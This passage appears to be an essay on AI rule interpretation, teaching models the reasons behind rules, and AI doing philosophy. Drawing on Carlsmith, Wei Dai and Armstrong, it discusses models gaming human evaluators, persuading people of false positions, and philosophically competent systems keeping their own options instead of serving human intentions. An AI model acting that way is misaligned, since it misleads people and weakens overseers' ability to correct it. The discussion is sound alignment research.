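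OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on an order of authority. In its late 2025 editions, OpenAI's own rules outrank instructions from developers, which outrank those from users. The model should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and if two of the highest-ranking principles conflict, it should default to inaction. This default is sensible for most requests to a chatbot, but a system halfway through an operation can cause harm by stopping.

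Courts have long had to apply rules to cases the rules' writers did not foresee. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues adapted two legal methods to AI. The first is to rewrite a rule when reasonable interpreters disagree about it, as a legislature or agency might. The second is to give the interpreter general guidelines for reading rules, like the "canons" courts use to interpret legal texts. In tests on 5,000 scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations, both methods made a panel of AI judges agree more often.

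Agreement is valuable, because two patients with the same question should not get different treatment from two copies of the same adviser, but it doesn't show that a reading is right. Take the rule "do not deceive the patient". An interpreter who keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words may let the adviser pick any true wording, since the patient ends up with no false belief. An interpreter who asks what the rule is for may say that it protects the patient's own decision, and so forbid the adviser from picking a wording to steer him. If every judge were told to read literally, they could agree perfectly on the reading that allows the steering. Somebody still has to choose the canon of interpretation, and in choosing it they decide how the concept applies to new cases.

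### Teaching the reasons behind a rule

The reason for a rule can apply to cases that the rule doesn't handle. Suppose developers train an AI medical adviser to give patients both survival and mortality figures. If it learns only the rule, it will follow it even for a patient whose choice depends on which figure comes first. If it also learns that the rule is meant to let patients make their own choices, it has reason to notice that the rule is failing. It might then present the figures twice, in different orders, or tell the patient that the order seems to affect his choice.

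So far there is only indirect evidence on whether models use reasons in this way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on differing amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Early training text about AI can therefore greatly affect a model's later behaviour. But a model might pick up good behaviour from such documents by imitation, without learning why the behaviour is good.

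In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, training Haiku 4.5 only to reflect in terms of Anthropic's constitution also made it more honest in its tasks. But the experiment did not separate the effect of the constitution's reasons from the effect of its rules or of thinking about honesty more often.

A more direct test would train three copies of a model on the same examples. The second copy would also get the rule, and the third would get both the rule and the reason for it. Researchers would then test all three on cases where the rule and the reason support different answers, such as the patient for whom giving both figures settles the matter. If only the third copy followed the reason, that would be good evidence that explanations help a model extend a concept. Repeating the test with a bad reason, such as protecting the hospital from lawsuits, would help show whether the model had learned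 to judge reasons or would follow any reason it was given.

### Grading without an answer key

One of the most critical comments under Carlsmith's essay lists five connected difficulties. Its author cites *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* as his own earlier writing, which identifies him as Wei Dai, who has warned for years that AI may turn out unusually bad at philosophy. One of the five is the worry about developers having to impose one philosophical tradition on everybody or reproduce them all. Dai also argues that:

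- human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and nothing more trustworthy stands behind it;
- human evaluations are not safe as a target for a system that optimizes better than any human;
- scalable oversight has been underwhelming so far and faces special difficulties in philosophy;
- a system may seem philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of human philosophy in time.

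He thinks that much of this follows from people's lack of a good explicit understanding of what philosophy is.

The lack of an answer key is less serious if the aim is human-like philosophy. What people would endorse after careful reflection is a fact about people, and developers can get evidence about it by having people reflect. This evidence wouldn't show that those people are right, as Carlsmith says of any consensus, but the human-like standard doesn't require them to be. If 20 people each spent five hours on a case, 10,000 cases would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 people. That would be expensive, but a large AI company could afford it if it thought the results mattered.

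Dai's point about optimization is harder to answer. A system trained to win the panel's approval may learn what panels approve of after five hours, including errors they would have found after fifty. Participants in debate experiments made errors of this kind when needless jargon and extra length persuaded them. Testing the system on held-out cases wouldn't reveal the problem if the people judging those cases made the same mistakes. Researchers could give a second panel far more time and compare its verdicts with the first panel's, which would at least show how fast approval changes with reflection.

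### Whose judgment to learn

Even careful panels will disagree. Armstrong replies that an AI assistant rarely has to settle fundamental ethical questions. It mostly needs the ethics of its role, such as not defrauding or deceiving people, obeying the law, serving the person it works for and asking when unsure. Moral theories differ widely, but he thinks they converge on norms of decent conduct.

This is a good answer for most of an assistant's work, but in the hard cases the role's own norms become unclear. The doctor and her colleague disagreed about the sixth case even though everyone agrees that an adviser shouldn't deceive a patient. A hospital could let each patient choose in advance between an adviser that always uses the standard wording and one that may depart from it to prevent bitter regret. That respects the disagreement, provided the adviser doesn't steer this choice too. The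 same approach can't work for experiments on pigs, because whether a laboratory may run them can't be decided separately for each person.

### Systems good at everything except philosophy

Dai's larger fear is that AI will surpass people in most fields while its philosophy lags behind or becomes distorted. Training works best with huge amounts of data or quick, easily obtained feedback, and philosophy has neither. Systems might then be better at making plausible arguments and convincing people of them than at finding good ones. By the time anyone noticed, he suggests, it could be too late to stop. He later added that there is a narrow way out if the systems realize that they are bad at philosophy and understand what follows from it. He expects them to lack this understanding by default too, but thinks that may be somewhat easier to fix.

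Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives three reasons for optimism. Philosophy requires no laboratory, so AI could make progress quickly. Superintelligent systems could find clever ways to build philosophically competent ones. And people evidently know some things about philosophy, so AI could plausibly imitate whatever enables them to know these things. Upgraded versions of current models might even be competent by default, deciding wisely and reflectively while leaving many questions unsolved.

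The last of the three reasons is the strongest, though it shows only that competent systems are possible, not that they will arrive in time. The speed at which AI systems can do philosophy is useful, but it also makes their work harder to check. Suppose every argument has three serious replies, and each of these has three more. The tenth round alone contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 arguments. An AI system could write them all in an afternoon, but no person could read them with care, and even philosophers who have read the same arguments often reach different conclusions. Someone has to judge which lines of argument are worth following, and if people leave that to the system, they are relying on the ability they wanted to check.

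A philosophically competent system might also be harder to direct. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, it seems such a system should have its own moral uncertainty and keep its options open, rather than blindly serve human intentions. A reply to that post suggests dividing the work among systems. Some would do philosophical research with no stake in acting on it, others would use the results to plan on behalf of people, and the rest would be tools that follow instructions and aren't meant to be philosophically competent. This division would suit questions that can wait for research, but it wouldn't help a surgical system that has a minute to interpret "save my hand if you can", because following that instruction already requires extending a concept.

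### Side effects of success

*Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing proofs?* raises the worry that training a system in philosophy could make it more dangerous. The system could become better at persuading people of false positions, and its misalignment could be harder to catch, because people find it hard to tell whether a philosophical position is correct. The post presents having AI write formal proofs in moral philosophy as more promising. People can check the steps of a proof, although they must still decide whether its assumptions describe what they care about.

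Armstrong expects his research to increase AI capabilities. To work out what people valued about smiles, a system has to learn a lot about what usually accompanies smiling, and the ability to learn this would help it pursue almost any other goal. He doesn't think capabilities research will help his work in the same way, because a system that only predicts can drop concepts that a system with values has to keep. One commenter doubts that his work would improve capabilities much in practice.

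He concludes that researchers should solve the problem while systems are weaker and easier to control, and build the solution in from the start. If he is right that alignment requires this ability, delay only means having to add it to a more powerful system. The argument is weaker for anyone who expects Carlsmith's default, in which capable systems learn how people extend concepts anyway.

Armstrong's plan to develop the method in a company is more doubtful. He argues that a company can keep dangerous ideas secret and decide who may use them, and he would give ownership of them to an independent ethics board. But he admits that investors and employees would want to profit, and he doesn't expect to be immune to that pressure himself. He concludes from OpenAI's history that a board has little power if the staff can move to a partner company. He proposes letting the board remove the dangerous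 ideas while the company makes money from safer by-products, which would at least make it less costly to give up the dangerous ones.

### Leaving the decisions to people

People could also decline to build systems that face such choices until they know how they want the choices made. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay calls a world in which superhuman manipulation is a real problem "absurdly dangerous", and wonders whether Carlsmith thinks a pause would be ideal but impossible. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, Dai imagines a wiser world that extensively debates slowing AI development until research on philosophical method catches up.

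Supporters of a pause disagree about its timing. Some think a pause would do far more good later, perhaps ten times as much, once AI can help with the problems the pause is meant to solve. Dai replies that there could be more than one pause. An early one would set a precedent, and if it lasted until people could build philosophically competent systems, those systems would be more useful during the next pause. He concedes that the best timing is unclear if society has the will for only one short pause. His case for an early pause is stronger if AI will be bad at philosophy, because waiting would then bring less of the help that supporters of a later pause expect.

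Some development could continue during a slowdown. A hospital could use an AI adviser to read scans but not to predict which treatment a patient will choose, while doctors and patients work out what they want from an adviser that makes such predictions. Some patients would be worse off, including the man whom a different wording would have saved from bitter regret. But the hospital could lift the restriction later, whereas patients who had spent years with a subtly manipulative adviser might no longer be good judges of whether to keep it.
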